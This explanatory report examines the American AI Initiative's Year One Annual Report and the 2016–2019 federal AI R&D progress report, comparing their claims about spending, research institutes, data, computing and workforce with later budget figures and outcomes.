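# The American AI Initiative's Year One Annual Report (2020) and the 2016–2019 AI research progress report

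## What was the American AI Initiative, and what are the two reports on it?

The American AI Initiative was a United States government programme on artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump launched it on 11 February 2019 by signing Executive Order 13859, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", and his administration described it as the national AI strategy. It covered research funding, government data and computing, regulation, technical standards, education, and the protection of American technology from rival states.

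The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published two reports on this work. The first, a progress report on federal AI research between 2016 and 2019, came out on 20 November 2019. The second, *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative: Year One Annual Report* (the Year One report), followed in February 2020 and covers the initiative as a whole. OSTP advises the president on science and had its own duties under the order, so it was reporting on a programme that it helped to run. From March 2019 the White House also presented the work to the public on a website, AI.gov.

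### The order

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. It binds federal agencies, and it cannot create money, because only Congress can appropriate funds. In the White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019), Trump set out five general principles and then six objectives for agencies to pursue:

- sustain investment in AI research and development, together with industry, universities and allies
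- give researchers better access to federal data, models and computing
- reduce barriers to the use of AI
- shape technical standards, at home and internationally
- train American AI researchers and users, federal workers among them
- carry out an action plan to protect the US advantage in AI against competitors and adversaries

Most of the duties fell on what the order calls "implementing agencies", which do basic AI research, build or use AI applications, give educational grants, or regulate uses of AI. The order does not list these agencies, and Trump left the choice to the co-chairs of the interagency Select Committee on AI. Other duties applied more broadly or more narrowly. The heads of all agencies had to review their data and models for material that outside researchers could use. Only the Departments of Defense, Commerce, Energy, and Health and Human Services, NASA, and the National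 Science Foundation had to favour AI when allotting time on their high-performance computers.

The order also set deadlines, and the table lists its main tasks. OMB is the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget and oversees regulation, and NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

| Objective | Task | Who had to do it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
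| Research | Name the programmes that would get AI priority and estimate the spending on each | Agencies that do or fund AI research | Each year, 90 days after their appropriations |
| Data | Ask the public which federal data and models it wanted opened or improved | OMB | 90 days after signing |
| Computing | Recommend ways to make cloud computing easier to use in federally funded research | Select Committee | 180 days after signing |
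| Barriers | Send agencies a memorandum on regulating AI | OMB | 180 days after signing |
| Barriers | Review their authority over AI and submit a plan to follow the memorandum | Implementing agencies with regulatory powers | 180 days after the memorandum |
| Standards | Publish a plan for the federal part in AI standards | NIST | 180 days after signing |
| Workforce | Give recommendations on AI education and jobs | Select Committee | 90 days after signing |
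| Protection | Deliver the action plan to the president, classified if need be | National security adviser, with OSTP and other agencies | 120 days after signing |

The order's wording on money is much looser. Agency heads had to "consider AI as an agency R&D priority", as far as their missions allowed, and to budget an amount "appropriate for this prioritization". Trump set no amount, minimum or rate of growth, and he made the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations". An agency that wanted to spend more on AI therefore had to take the money from other work or ask Congress for it. An agency that changed nothing could argue that its existing budget was already appropriate. No one outside government could take a lagging agency to court, since the order's last section rules out any enforceable right. But the order did create a duty to report spending, a real change that gave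 the public an AI research figure for each civilian agency.

For these purposes, the White House defined AI circularly, as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI". The list that follows is broad, covering core techniques, prototypes, the adaptation of existing techniques, supporting hardware, datasets and standards. A laboratory inventing a new learning method and a weather service applying an old one to satellite pictures would both count. Agencies therefore had considerable room to decide what to report as AI.

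### The people and committees

Congress created OSTP in 1976. It does much of its coordinating through the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body that presidents use to align science policy across agencies. According to the Year One report, three groups under that council handled AI.

The Select Committee on AI, the most senior of the three groups, was made up of the heads of the departments and agencies that do most federal AI research. The White House had chartered it in May 2018, nine months before the order. A subcommittee of agency AI leaders carried out the committee's decisions and maintained the government's research plan. The third group, a working group of programme managers and technical experts, helped to coordinate AI projects and compiled the government-wide spending total. It belonged to the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development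 (NITRD) Program, through which agencies coordinate their computing research and report its budgets to Congress.

Michael Kratsios, the Chief Technology Officer of the United States, and his deputy, Lynne Parker, signed the letter that opens the Year One report. Kratsios had also spoken for the government about the progress report three months earlier.

The American AI Initiative was created by executive order. It is separate from the similarly named programme that Congress later established through the National AI Initiative Act. The office that carries out the Act dates from January 2021, according to NITRD.

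### The research plan

The progress report is organized around the National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan. The Obama administration issued the plan in 2016 with seven strategies, which cover long-term research; ways for people and AI to work together; the ethical, legal and social effects of AI; safety and security; shared datasets and test environments; benchmarks and standards; and the needs of the research workforce. The Trump administration updated the plan in June 2019 and added an eighth strategy, on partnerships between government and the private sector.

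Work on the update began in August 2018, again before the order, when the administration asked the Select Committee to refresh the plan. The committee asked for public comments, which, together with a review by agencies, supported keeping all seven strategies. NITRD's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) reports that respondents also wanted more attention to making AI trustworthy. The plan at the centre of the Trump strategy was therefore largely the Obama plan with additions.

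OSTP said explicitly that the plan sets no research agenda for any single agency. Each agency follows its own mission and budget, and the plan describes the areas that the whole portfolio should cover. A project can therefore easily be "consistent with the plan", since it is hard to think of an AI project that would fit none of the eight headings.

### The progress report

In a press release preserved in UC Davis' *Federal Progress Report on Advancing AI R&D* (2019), OSTP presented the progress report as the "first periodic compilation" of federal AI research arranged to match the plan. The 40-page report goes over the research three times, first by strategy, then by sector of the economy, then by agency. Boxes in the margins highlight individual projects. MeriTalk's *Feds Advancing AI R&D, OSTP Report Finds* counted 23 agencies in the report.

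Its official summary, in NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report*, has three key messages: the government is investing in a broad range of new AI ideas, the country gains from having many agencies fund AI for their own purposes, and federal investments "have generated impactful breakthroughs that are revolutionizing our society for the better". Only the third is about results. It is also by far the hardest to establish, and the support for it has to come from the report's examples.

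The largest is AI Next, a campaign of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm. DARPA's *AI Next* describes a commitment of more than $2 billion over several years, announced in September 2018 and spread across about 50 programmes. The aims include AI that is harder to fool and needs less data and power, and the automation of tasks such as vetting people for security clearances. It is a serious research effort, but the $2 billion is the amount promised, some of the 50 programmes already existed, and DARPA announced the campaign five months before Trump signed the order.

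Researchers in another DARPA programme, on explainable AI, showed a system a photograph of a bird. One neural network identified it as a downy woodpecker, and a second network, trained alongside the first, wrote a sentence citing its black and white plumage and the red spot on its crown as the reasons. According to Federal Times' *Can the federal government be sure its AI isn't biased* (2019), OSTP stressed that the system composed these sentences afresh rather than choosing them from a stock. The hope was that people who could read the reasons could also catch cases where the system had learned the wrong lesson from its training data. This example doesn't show how often the written reasons match what actually drove the first network's choice, which a user would need to know before relying on them.

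The Department of Energy's example is anomaly detection, the search for unusual signals that may point to a cyberattack. Older methods raised too many false alarms and used only a small part of the available data. The department's researchers used more sensor data and deep reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and reward. OSTP said the resulting detector was more efficient. Federal Times did not report how much false alarms fell.

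Two projects funded by the National Science Foundation are more informative because each reached a definite finding. In one, researchers found that fairness criteria, the rules developers impose on an algorithm so that it treats groups of people alike, do not generally improve people's well-being over time and can sometimes do harm. In the other, researchers broke several neural network defences that had looked strong against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly to make a system err. OSTP concluded that AI security would be a lasting problem. Both projects revealed weaknesses in the techniques of the time and were well worth the public money.

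Other entries mostly just report activity. *White House Issues Progress Report on Federal Investments to Push AI R&D* (Edwards, 2019) mentions a National Institutes of Health algorithm to detect an age-related eye disease and the Department of Homeland Security's use of AI to help first responders.

OSTP fairly described the activities in the report as "highlights" that offered "a glimpse" of federal research, but this selectivity limits the report's use as evidence. Agencies supplied accounts of their own work, and the report lists successes without giving the total number of projects, so a reader cannot tell whether the woodpecker project is typical of DARPA's work or the best of fifty. Henry Kautz, who headed a computing division at the National Science Foundation, wrote when he passed on the press release that his division and its parent directorate had been "deeply involved" in creating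 the report. People who choose which research to fund are well placed to explain it, but less well placed to say when it was disappointing.

The official summary contains no targets that agencies had to meet, no common measure of progress and no project that fell short. Federal Times called the report a glowing evaluation and "light on details". Its reporter, Andrew Eversden, gave the example of Homeland Security, which had named bias in AI as a priority and was "applying and extending" its existing tools to deal with it. He found no real account of how the department had used those tools or judged them a success, and little on the government's next steps. The nearest thing to failure in his account is the two National Science Foundation results, which concern shortcomings in AI techniques, not in federal programmes.

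OSTP's press release described the research as delivering on the Trump administration's national strategy. But the period the report covers begins in 2016, under President Barack Obama, who left office in January 2017. When the report came out, the updated plan was five months old and the order nine months old. Research takes years, so agencies must have started much of the work under the 2016 plan or under no plan at all. The progress report is better read as a selection of what federal agencies were funding in those years than as a record of what the American AI Initiative produced.

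The National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024), a successor published in July 2024, lists the AI working group and the AI subcommittee as its authors. It follows nine strategies, the ninth of which is international collaboration, and its title includes the word "trustworthy". According to the summary in NITRD's *2020–2024 Progress Report*, the material is organized by strategy and then by agency, without the separate review by sector, so agencies still present their own contributions.

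### The Year One report

The Year One report is short, with 29 numbered pages after the opening letter and summary, the last four of which contain notes, abbreviations and copyright information. OSTP described it as both a summary of progress and a long-term vision, and the two are often hard to tell apart. For instance, the closing passage on public trust in the government's own use of AI is mainly a promise that the government "will develop a governance approach".

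The Year One Annual Report has six chapters, on research, data and computing, barriers, the workforce, the international environment, and AI in government services. Each opens with a quotation from the order. The chapters only partly match the order's six objectives. OSTP covered standards in the chapter on barriers. The chapter on international work is based on one of the order's principles. The chapter on government services has no corresponding objective and opens with the order's general remark that AI will affect nearly every agency.

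The sixth objective, the action plan to protect the American advantage, is the only one that no chapter of the Year One report covers. At the head of the international chapter, OSTP quoted the relevant principle but ended the quotation after the part about opening markets for American companies, omitting Trump's next words, "while protecting our technological advantage in AI". The reason may be innocent, since the order allowed officials to classify the plan. But someone who read only the Year One report would not learn that the order required the plan or whether anyone had delivered it.

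OSTP also provided a timeline of government "Actions to Advance the American AI Initiative" instead of going through the order's tasks and deadlines one by one. The timeline includes a White House summit with industry in May 2018 and a July 2018 memorandum on research budgets, both of which predate the initiative. It also includes the Defense Department's AI strategy, which appeared in the same month as the order, too soon to be a result of it. The chapters include even earlier steps: an apprenticeship order of June 2017, a drone programme of October 2017 and the approval of an AI device for diabetic eye disease in April 2018. OSTP gave the dates openly, and earlier steps belong in a history of the administration's AI policy, but they are not evidence of what the order achieved in its first year.

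In their letter, Kratsios and Parker claimed five firsts: the first president to make AI a research priority, the first international statement on AI principles, the first strategy for AI standards, the first government-wide report of civilian AI research spending, and the first AI regulatory document. Nearly all of these firsts are priorities, statements or publications, which are easy to verify and come before any effect on research, workers or industry. The letter also praised the administration for having "called for record amounts" of research investment, which refers to requests, not money Congress had granted.

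The Year One report relies on the progress report for research results. Its half-page on the subject repeats the progress report's description of how its material is arranged and restates the third key message almost word for word, adding "It is clear that" at the start. Of the Year One report's 63 notes, 59 link to US government pages. The other four link to the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich democracies, and to a statement by the G7 governments. None links to an outside assessment of the initiative.

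## Did federal spending on AI research rise as the reports said, and were the institutes built?

Federal spending on AI research rose after 2019, and the promised institutes exist. But the White House measured the rise by comparing one budget request with another, and the later totals cover more agencies and more kinds of work than the early ones. The increase attributable to the American AI Initiative is much smaller than the headline increase.

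### The $973.5 million figure

The main spending figure in the Year One report, $973.5 million for fiscal year 2020 (FY2020, October 2019 to September 2020), is the amount President Trump requested, although OSTP called it federal "investments in AI R&D". The White House labelled the number "FY2020 Budget Proposal" in an August 2020 release, which appears in AIwire's *White House Releases New Federal AI and QIS Investment Numbers* (2020).

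Each budget year has three figures: the amount the president requests, the amount Congress enacts, and the actual amount agencies later report. Congress does not appropriate a single sum for AI research, so the enacted figure is the agencies' estimate of how much of their appropriations will go to AI. The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD Supplement to the President's FY2021 Budget* (2020) put the enacted figure for FY2020 at $1,118.3 million. The council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2022 Budget* (2021) put the actual figure at $1,426.0 million, which is nearly 50% more than the Year One report's figure.

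Readers in February 2020 could not judge whether the $973.5 million requested for FY2020 was a lot, because nobody had counted an earlier year in the same way. Six months later, the National Science and Technology Council put actual FY2019 spending at $1,114.6 million. The request was 13% below that, but the two figures may not cover the same offices. The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy, part of the Energy Department, accounted for $170.2 million of the FY2019 total and nothing the year after. If the request also excluded it, the request was about 3% above what the other agencies had spent in FY2019.

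The figure also excludes the Department of Defense, which did not publish its direct spending on AI research at the time. The total does include the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, so "non-defense" here means "outside the Department of Defense".

### How NITRD counts AI money

NITRD sorts budgets into subject categories, and AI was one of the 11 for FY2021. If a programme is mainly about AI, its whole budget goes in the AI category. If it has another main purpose, its budget goes in the category for that purpose, and NITRD adds the AI portion to the AI total. For example, research on general methods of machine vision is in the AI category, while research on robots is in the robotics category and only its AI portion counts towards the AI total.

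Agencies estimate those portions very differently. In the FY2021 request, the National Science Foundation (NSF) counted all $57.6 million of its robotics research as AI, while the National Institutes of Health (NIH) counted $2.1 million of its $14.5 million. Both may be right about their own projects, but the rule leaves much to judgement.

The shares can also change. In the 2020 tables, NIH counted 6.7% of its research on large-scale data as AI in each year from FY2019 to FY2021. The share is 9.6% for all three years in the 2021 tables, and 40.3% for all three years in the National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026). NIH apparently works out one percentage and applies it to every year in a table. Its data research may well have come to use far more AI, but raising the percentage adds hundreds of millions of dollars to the AI total without any new appropriation.

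### The 54% increase

For FY2021, Trump requested $912.0 million for programmes mainly about AI and $590.5 million for AI work in other categories, or $1,502.5 million in all. NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* puts this total 54.3% above the FY2020 request and 34.4% above the amount enacted for FY2020. The second comparison is fairer because it starts from money that Congress had provided. The total was 5.4% above the $1,426.0 million that agencies later reported for FY2020, but officials could not have known that figure when they wrote the request.

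Congress then enacted $1,534.4 million, slightly more than Trump had asked for. The request was still not a complete success because of where the money went.

| AI research, $ million | FY2020 enacted | FY2021 request | FY2021 enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 509.7 | 831.2 | 582.0 |
| National Institutes of Health | 193.9 | 176.8 | 333.6 |
| Department of Agriculture | 54.9 | 129.6 | 145.2 |
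| Energy: Office of Science | 71.0 | 124.5 | 124.4 |
| Energy: efficiency and renewables | 63.2 | 4.3 | 92.2 |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 27.6 | 52.7 | 31.8 |
| All civilian agencies | 1,118.3 | 1,502.5 | 1,534.4 |

NSF was the centre of the plan and accounted for 84% of the requested increase. It ended up $249 million short of the request and slightly below its actual FY2020 spending of $592.4 million. NIH and the energy efficiency office, both of which Trump had wanted to cut, made up most of the difference. The Energy Department's Office of Science got almost exactly the $54 million increase it was promised, and the Agriculture Department got more than the request.

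The Year One report also cited an additional $50 million at NIH for AI research on chronic disease, but the request table shows NIH's AI total falling by $17 million. Either NIH left the new money out of the figures it submitted, or larger cuts to its other AI work offset the increase.

NITRD put NSF's FY2021 request for AI at about $830 million. OSTP's Year One report put it at "over $850 million", which fits a third figure, $868.09 million, loosely rounded down. The $37 million gap between NITRD's count and the highest figure probably reflects AI education, since the National Science and Technology Council noted a year later that NSF was putting $73.6 million into AI education on top of the research that NITRD counted. OSTP described the request as a "70-plus percent increase", but on NITRD's count it was 63% above the enacted amount.

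### The pledge to double spending

Trump's FY2021 budget also came with a pledge to double non-defense AI research spending by FY2022, from $973.5 million to $1,947 million. In August 2020 the White House announced that the doubling was on track. This was true of budget requests, the second of which had covered a little over half of the planned increase.

Trump left office in January 2021, before he could submit a budget for FY2022. President Joe Biden requested $1,670.2 million for non-defense AI research that year, 8.8% more than Congress had enacted for FY2021 and $277 million short of the pledge. NITRD later reported actual FY2022 spending of $2,914.1 million, which looks like a tripling of the original figure. The next table breaks the rise into steps.

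| Step | From, $ million | To, $ million | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress funds FY2020 above the request | 973.5 | 1,118.3 | +144.8 |
| Agencies report higher actual spending for FY2020 | 1,118.3 | 1,426.0 | +307.7 |
| Congress funds FY2021 | 1,426.0 | 1,534.4 | +108.4 |
| Biden requests an increase for FY2022 | 1,534.4 | 1,670.2 | +135.8 |
| Agencies report actual FY2022 spending, defense included | 1,670.2 | 2,914.1 | +1,243.9 |

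Nearly two thirds of the rise is in the last step, where what was counted also changed. NITRD's introduction to the $2,914.1 million total still describes "nondefense investments", but the agencies it covers include several parts of the Defense Department. GovWin's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2022) noted the new defense reporting when it first appeared in late 2022. The AI portion of large-scale data research also came to $413 million, almost four times the amount in Biden's request, which suggests that a change like NIH's new percentage had already affected the figure. Congress may have added money too, but the published totals do not separate the three causes.

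The two steps in which Congress clearly provided more come to $253 million, or 13% of the rise. Congress passed the FY2021 appropriations in December 2020, while Trump was still president, so his administration can reasonably claim a part in both. Biden's request added another 7%.

Civilian agencies spent more than $1,947 million in FY2022 unless defense made up more than $967 million of the total. Defense AI research came to $806 million in FY2024, the first year for which the 2026 supplement itemises it. If the FY2022 amount was similar, civilian agencies spent about $2.1 billion and the government narrowly met the pledge, though under another president. This estimate accepts the low starting figure. Doubling what agencies actually spent in FY2020 would have required $2,852 million, which even the total including defense only just exceeds.

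### Cuts elsewhere and the case for far more

The AI increase came in a budget that cut much other research, which was the main criticism at the time. NITRD's own tables support the critics. The FY2021 request for all computing research was $6.5 billion, 2.4% less than the $6.67 billion Congress had enacted for FY2020. The council presented it as an 18% increase by comparing it with the previous request. That request was itself 3.4% below the FY2019 level, according to Federal Budget IQ's *White House Report Increases Focus on AI* (2019).

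Trump proposed spending 34% more on AI and about 10% less on the rest of federal computing research. At NSF, AI was to gain $321 million and other computing research was to lose $172 million, so cuts to neighbouring fields would have covered more than half of AI's gain. AI depends on networks, data systems and high-performance computers, and his proposal would have cut several of those categories.

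Others thought the totals were far too small. In its 2021 final report, the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body set up by Congress, recommended that non-defense AI research funding reach $32 billion a year by 2026, more than 20 times what Congress enacted for FY2021. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that cites the commission's work, has argued that future forms of AI will need large resources for energy, computing and chips, and that China's government is raising its research spending to catch up with the United States, whose lead rests largely on private firms (SCSP, 2024).

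OSTP anticipated this kind of argument in the Year One report, where it maintained that the quality and impact of research investments matter as well as the dollar total, "perhaps more importantly". It also held that government should not be the main driver of innovation and should fund work on problems that companies are unlikely to solve. The second argument is sound within limits, since a company has little reason to fund work with no commercial return. The first needs evidence of quality, which the progress report's selected highlights do not provide.

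Spending stayed far below the commission's target. The latest totals, which come from the 2026 supplement and include defense, are about $3.9 billion in actual spending for FY2024 and an estimated $4.2 billion for FY2025. Trump, now in his second term, requested $2.8 billion for FY2026, a third less than the FY2025 estimate. The civilian part is about $2.2 billion, or 7% of the commission's target. Michael Kratsios, who signed the opening letter of the Year One report, now directs OSTP and chairs the council that published these figures.

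The National Science and Technology Council gave two reasons for the fall. It said that agencies were looking for savings, and that actual spending in priority fields tends to exceed requests because researchers submit more proposals that fit the priorities. The second reason has some support, since Congress enacted about $3.0 billion for FY2024, according to NITRD, and agencies finally reported $3.9 billion. But that reason does not explain why this request is so far below earlier ones, such as the $3.3 billion that Biden sought for FY2025.

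Whether NSF's AI funding rises or falls in the FY2026 request depends on what is counted. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reported that Trump wanted to cut the agency by $4.9 billion, to $3.9 billion, while keeping AI at its current level. NSF's own budget table supports this, showing that AI funding would rise from $636 million in FY2024 to $655 million in FY2026. NITRD's figures show NSF's AI research falling from $825 million to $517 million over the same two years. Most of that fall is in programmes that are partly about AI, so cuts to other fields would reduce AI research too.

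As in his first term, Trump has also proposed cuts to federal research more widely. The Congressional Research Service calculated that the FY2026 request for all federal research was 6% below the previous year's level. Buntz (2026), in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*, reported that the FY2027 proposal combined a 10% cut in non-defense research with $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers. Congress may not follow these requests. It gave civilian AI research more than Trump asked for in both FY2020 and FY2021.

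### The National AI Research Institutes

The National AI Research Institutes are university-based centres, each working on one theme for several years with money from NSF or a partner agency. In February 2020 none had received an award, though NSF had a programme to create them and there was a request for more money. OSTP nonetheless wrote in the Year One report that the institutes "serve as focal points" for research and training, and that the FY2021 budget would pay for "several additional" ones.

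NSF and the Department of Agriculture made the first seven institute awards in August 2020, worth $140 million over five years, or about $4 million a year for each institute. NSF paid for five, which work on the foundations of machine learning, AI in physics, the discovery and manufacture of molecules, AI that helps students learn together, and trustworthy AI for weather and ocean forecasting. The Department of Agriculture paid for the other two, on farming and on food systems. The National Science and Technology Council put the seven institutes' combined first-year budget at $33.6 million.

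Another 11 institutes followed in 2021, bringing the total to 18, with a projected cost of $360 million over their five-year terms. The administration therefore delivered on the institutes, and did so quickly. The first awards came six months after the Year One report, and Trump's successor expanded the programme. Congress also made the programme more secure than an executive order could, by naming NSF as the lead agency in the National AI Initiative Act.

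OSTP had named four departments that would partner with NSF, but they followed through unevenly. By the end of 2021, Agriculture was paying for four institutes and Homeland Security had put $1.4 million into three. Transportation had committed money but not yet assigned it to any institute. Veterans Affairs set up its own institute outside the NSF programme.

Funding for the NSF-led institutes rose from $74.4 million enacted for FY2021 to $77.9 million in actual spending in FY2022 and $118.5 million in FY2023, when the Education and Defense Departments also contributed. It fell to $69.0 million enacted for FY2024, and Biden requested $72.3 million for FY2025. The drop may be less serious than it looks, because agencies sometimes pay for several years of a grant at once. One institute, for example, received $12 million in FY2021 and was due to receive nothing in FY2022. Even in the best year,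 the institutes received less than 4% of the AI research total.

The five-year terms of the first seven awards ended around 2025. The 2026 supplement lists the institutes among the government's important AI investments, but unlike earlier supplements it gives no budget for them and refers readers to NSF's website. Congress requires the supplement to cover progress on the institutes, but without budget figures it does not show which of the first seven received more money or how the proposed cuts to NSF would affect the others.

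## What came of the claims about data, computing, workforce and international work?

The order also told agencies to share data and computing time, train people for AI work and seek allies abroad. Much of this needed little new money. Access to computing improved the most, mainly through a programme that Congress set in motion after the Year One report. The order led to little new federal data for AI, and the big training figure is a total of companies' promises. The United States backed the international AI principles praised in the report, but many other countries also worked on them.

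### Data

In the Year One report, OSTP wrote that "many efforts are underway" to make federal data more available for AI research. Its evidence was a request for public comment, a government-wide data strategy and one dataset.

In July 2019, the Office of Management and Budget asked the public which data and models the government should open or improve for AI, in *Identifying Priority Access or Quality Improvements for Federal Data and Models* (2019). Michael Kratsios said at the time that the government had to balance access against privacy and civil liberties, according to Nextgov's *OMB* (2019). The Federal Data Strategy's *2020 Action Plan Progress*, an official tracker last updated in January 2021, records 28 comments and lists privacy as the largest barrier. Many commenters also wanted cleaner data, consistent fields and better records of where the data came from.

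Twenty-eight comments was a small response, given that agencies listed 391,352 datasets in their inventories in 2020 and the consultation on the data strategy as a whole drew 601 written comments.

The administration set the goal behind the Federal Data Strategy in March 2018 and began collecting ideas that June, according to the strategy's *2020 Action Plan*. OSTP, however, presented the strategy as established in 2019, and Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, described it as following from the order. The order contributed one of the plan's 20 actions, on data and models for AI research. The table shows that action's three milestones.

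| Milestone | Deadline | Status in January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify barriers to access and limits on quality | 29 February 2020 | Complete, through the request for comment |
| Provide technical formats for agencies' data inventories | 31 December 2020 | Waiting for guidance on open data |
| Run a pilot to show how to improve access to data useful for AI | 31 December 2020 | Partly complete, as a prototype questionnaire on the risks of algorithms |

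The tracker's entries have no labels, so the last two matches are based on the order of the entries. If the matches are right, the pilot's purpose had changed. The questionnaire, which follows a Canadian model, may help an agency judge whether an automated system is safe to use, but it gives researchers no data. OMB didn't issue the guidance to agencies until January 2025, six years after Congress passed the law that called for it.

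The next year's plan moved further from the original aim. The Federal Data Strategy's *Community of Practice and Shared Solution Actions* repeats the order's call for public access to data, but its four AI milestones for 2021 are about finishing the assessment tool and listing how agencies use AI, not opening datasets.

The Year One report includes only one dataset, which is also its only example of better access to data. It comes from a highway safety study in which researchers recorded more than 3,000 volunteer drivers on ordinary trips. The recordings would be valuable for work on driver assistance and automated vehicles, but they are very hard to share because they include drivers' faces and routes. Agencies had not yet worked out how to open the dataset, though NSF and the Federal Highway Administration were studying privacy techniques that would let researchers use it remotely.

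Other federal data did improve in this period, but not because of the order. By December 2020, according to the tracker, 96 of the government's 173 main geographic datasets were available through online data services, and 167 had online descriptions that software could read. Agencies did this work under the Geospatial Data Act of 2018, though AI researchers can use the data too.

The best example of a dataset prepared for AI came during an emergency in March 2020, a month after the Year One report. OSTP, the National Library of Medicine and several private research groups released about 29,000 scientific articles on coronaviruses in a form that software could read, and asked AI researchers to build tools to search them. Most of the content was published research, not government data, but the release showed that the White House could get a useful dataset out within weeks when it had a definite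 purpose and partners ready to do the work.

Later efforts have concentrated on making data usable. An OSTP subcommittee released a pilot four-level scale for agencies to judge how ready their data is for AI, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *AI-Ready Open Data*. The National Science Foundation has also put $83 million into research data systems, according to its *NSF announces $83M investment in integrated data systems and services*. These steps address commenters' 2019 complaints about data quality.

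### Computing

The order directed six agencies to favour AI when allotting time on their high-performance computers. OSTP wrote that agencies "are prioritizing" AI, but gave no figures for the share of computer time that went to AI before or after the order. Without those figures, nobody outside the agencies could tell whether they had changed how they allotted time.

Its example was a partnership in which the Department of Energy lent its largest supercomputers to the National Cancer Institute. One of the partnership's projects developed software that reads pathology reports for cancer registries, which is slow to do by hand. But the two agencies began the partnership in 2016, under President Obama. The supercomputers on the White House's AI.gov website have a similar history. The Energy Department introduced Summit in June 2018, and NSF funded another, Frontera, the same year. The department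 announced a third, Frontier, in May 2019 and expected it to be the world's most powerful computer in 2021. It reached the top of the rankings in 2022. Governments plan such machines years ahead, so an order signed in February 2019 could affect who used them but had little to do with whether they were built.

Cloud computing, in which researchers rent time on a company's machines over the internet, was a more practical option for most universities. The Year One report gives two examples. It says NSF had "funded an entity" to help academic computer scientists use commercial clouds. This was CloudBank, which subsidises access and helps first-time users. Assahifa's *US law sets stage for boost to artificial intelligence research* describes one researcher, Frias-Martinez, who planned to use CloudBank to study the movements of thousands of Baltimore residents, while protecting their privacy, and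 find bottlenecks in public transport. The other example is STRIDES, a partnership between NIH and commercial cloud providers for biomedical researchers, which NIH launched in 2018, before the order.

Both programmes made it easier for scientists without a local supercomputer to rent the computing power they needed, and the government did not have to build anything. But cloud time costs money for as long as the research lasts, so the subsidies help only while they are funded.

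The order also required recommendations on cloud computing by August 2019. Six months after that date, the Year One report described agencies as still "exploring" the obstacles and did not mention the missed deadline. The National Science and Technology Council's *Recommendations for Leveraging Cloud Computing Resources* (2020) appeared on 17 November 2020. Researchers had too little training and had to use different access methods for different clouds, according to MeriTalk's *White House Panel Issues Report on Leveraging Cloud for AI R&D*. The council made four recommendations: run pilot projects, improve training, collect good practice on logging in to several systems, and publish advice on moving work between them. These steps are sensible but small, and they don't address who should pay for the computing.

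In July 2022 the National Science and Technology Council (2022) followed up with *Lessons Learned from Federal Use of Cloud Computing*. According to its official summary, the report covers agencies' progress on the order's instruction about high-performance computers, although its subject is commercial cloud services. The two overlap, since cloud companies can rent out very powerful machines. But measuring how much time on the government's own supercomputers went to AI would require different figures.

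Congress took up the larger question of cost in the National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021. The act led to a task force on a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared service through which researchers across the country could get computing, data and models. The NAIRR Task Force (2022) argued that this would bring in a wider range of researchers and help with work such as auditing AI systems and making them safer. OSTP had made a similar argument for "democratizing access" to cloud computing in the Year One report, but the task force proposed a far bigger response, which it estimated in 2023 would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

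NSF started a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource in January 2024, with computing and other help from companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026), but NSF is now making the resource permanent, and on 1 September 2026 it announced an operations centre to run it. NSF's *NSF establishes operations center for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* reports that the pilot supported more than 800 research projects and had over 25 private partners. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, counts about 900 research teams and educators from all 50 states.

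The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead the operations centre with $35 million over five years. The money pays for a single website for users, for training and support, and for coordination between the organisations that supply the computers. It does not pay for a large number of new machines, so it is not directly comparable with the task force's $2.6 billion. The resource therefore still depends on what companies and other federal programmes are willing to contribute. Companies can stop donating computing time, or favour research that suits their products.

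The National AI Research Resource is nonetheless the most substantial result in any of the four areas. The American AI Initiative deserves some credit for it because it made access to computing a national aim. Congress, the Biden administration and NSF did most of the remaining work, and Trump's second administration has kept the resource going. Bruch reports that the centre's leaders see it as supporting the Genesis Mission, the current White House programme for using AI in science.

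### Workforce

The largest number in the workforce chapter of the Year One report is from the Pledge to America's Workers, under which more than 400 companies had pledged by February 2020 to create over 14 million opportunities for education, training and reskilling. That is about 35,000 per company, or roughly one for every 12 people in the American labour force. A year earlier, the White House had reported on AI.gov that over 200 companies had pledged more than six and a half million opportunities.

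These are promises about the future, and the pledge does not limit them to AI. On-the-job training for a shop assistant could count, as could a machine learning course for a programmer. Signing did not legally oblige companies to keep their promises. The published total also does not separate new courses from those that companies would have run anyway, so readers cannot use it to judge the pledge's effect.

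Outside scrutiny at the time focused mainly on how Trump described the pledge. In November 2019 he said that his daughter Ivanka Trump, who promoted it, had created 14 million jobs. Fact-checkers pointed out that the companies had promised training, much of it for people they already employed, and that the whole economy had added fewer than 7 million jobs since he took office. The Year One report uses the more careful word "opportunities". But it puts the number in a chapter on training "an AI-ready workforce", which makes the number look like evidence about AI skills.

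Most of the chapter's other measures came before the order. Trump signed the apprenticeship order in June 2017 and the memorandum on computer science education that September. He created the National Council for the American Worker in July 2018, and the government's plan for science and technology education followed in December. These could all help people prepare for AI work. But President Biden revoked the apprenticeship order in 2021, and the Labor Department closed the apprenticeship scheme the following year.

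OSTP also described the 2017 memorandum more generously than the White House's own website did. The Year One report describes it as "committing $200 million in grant funds", while AI.gov says it set a "goal" of at least $200 million a year.

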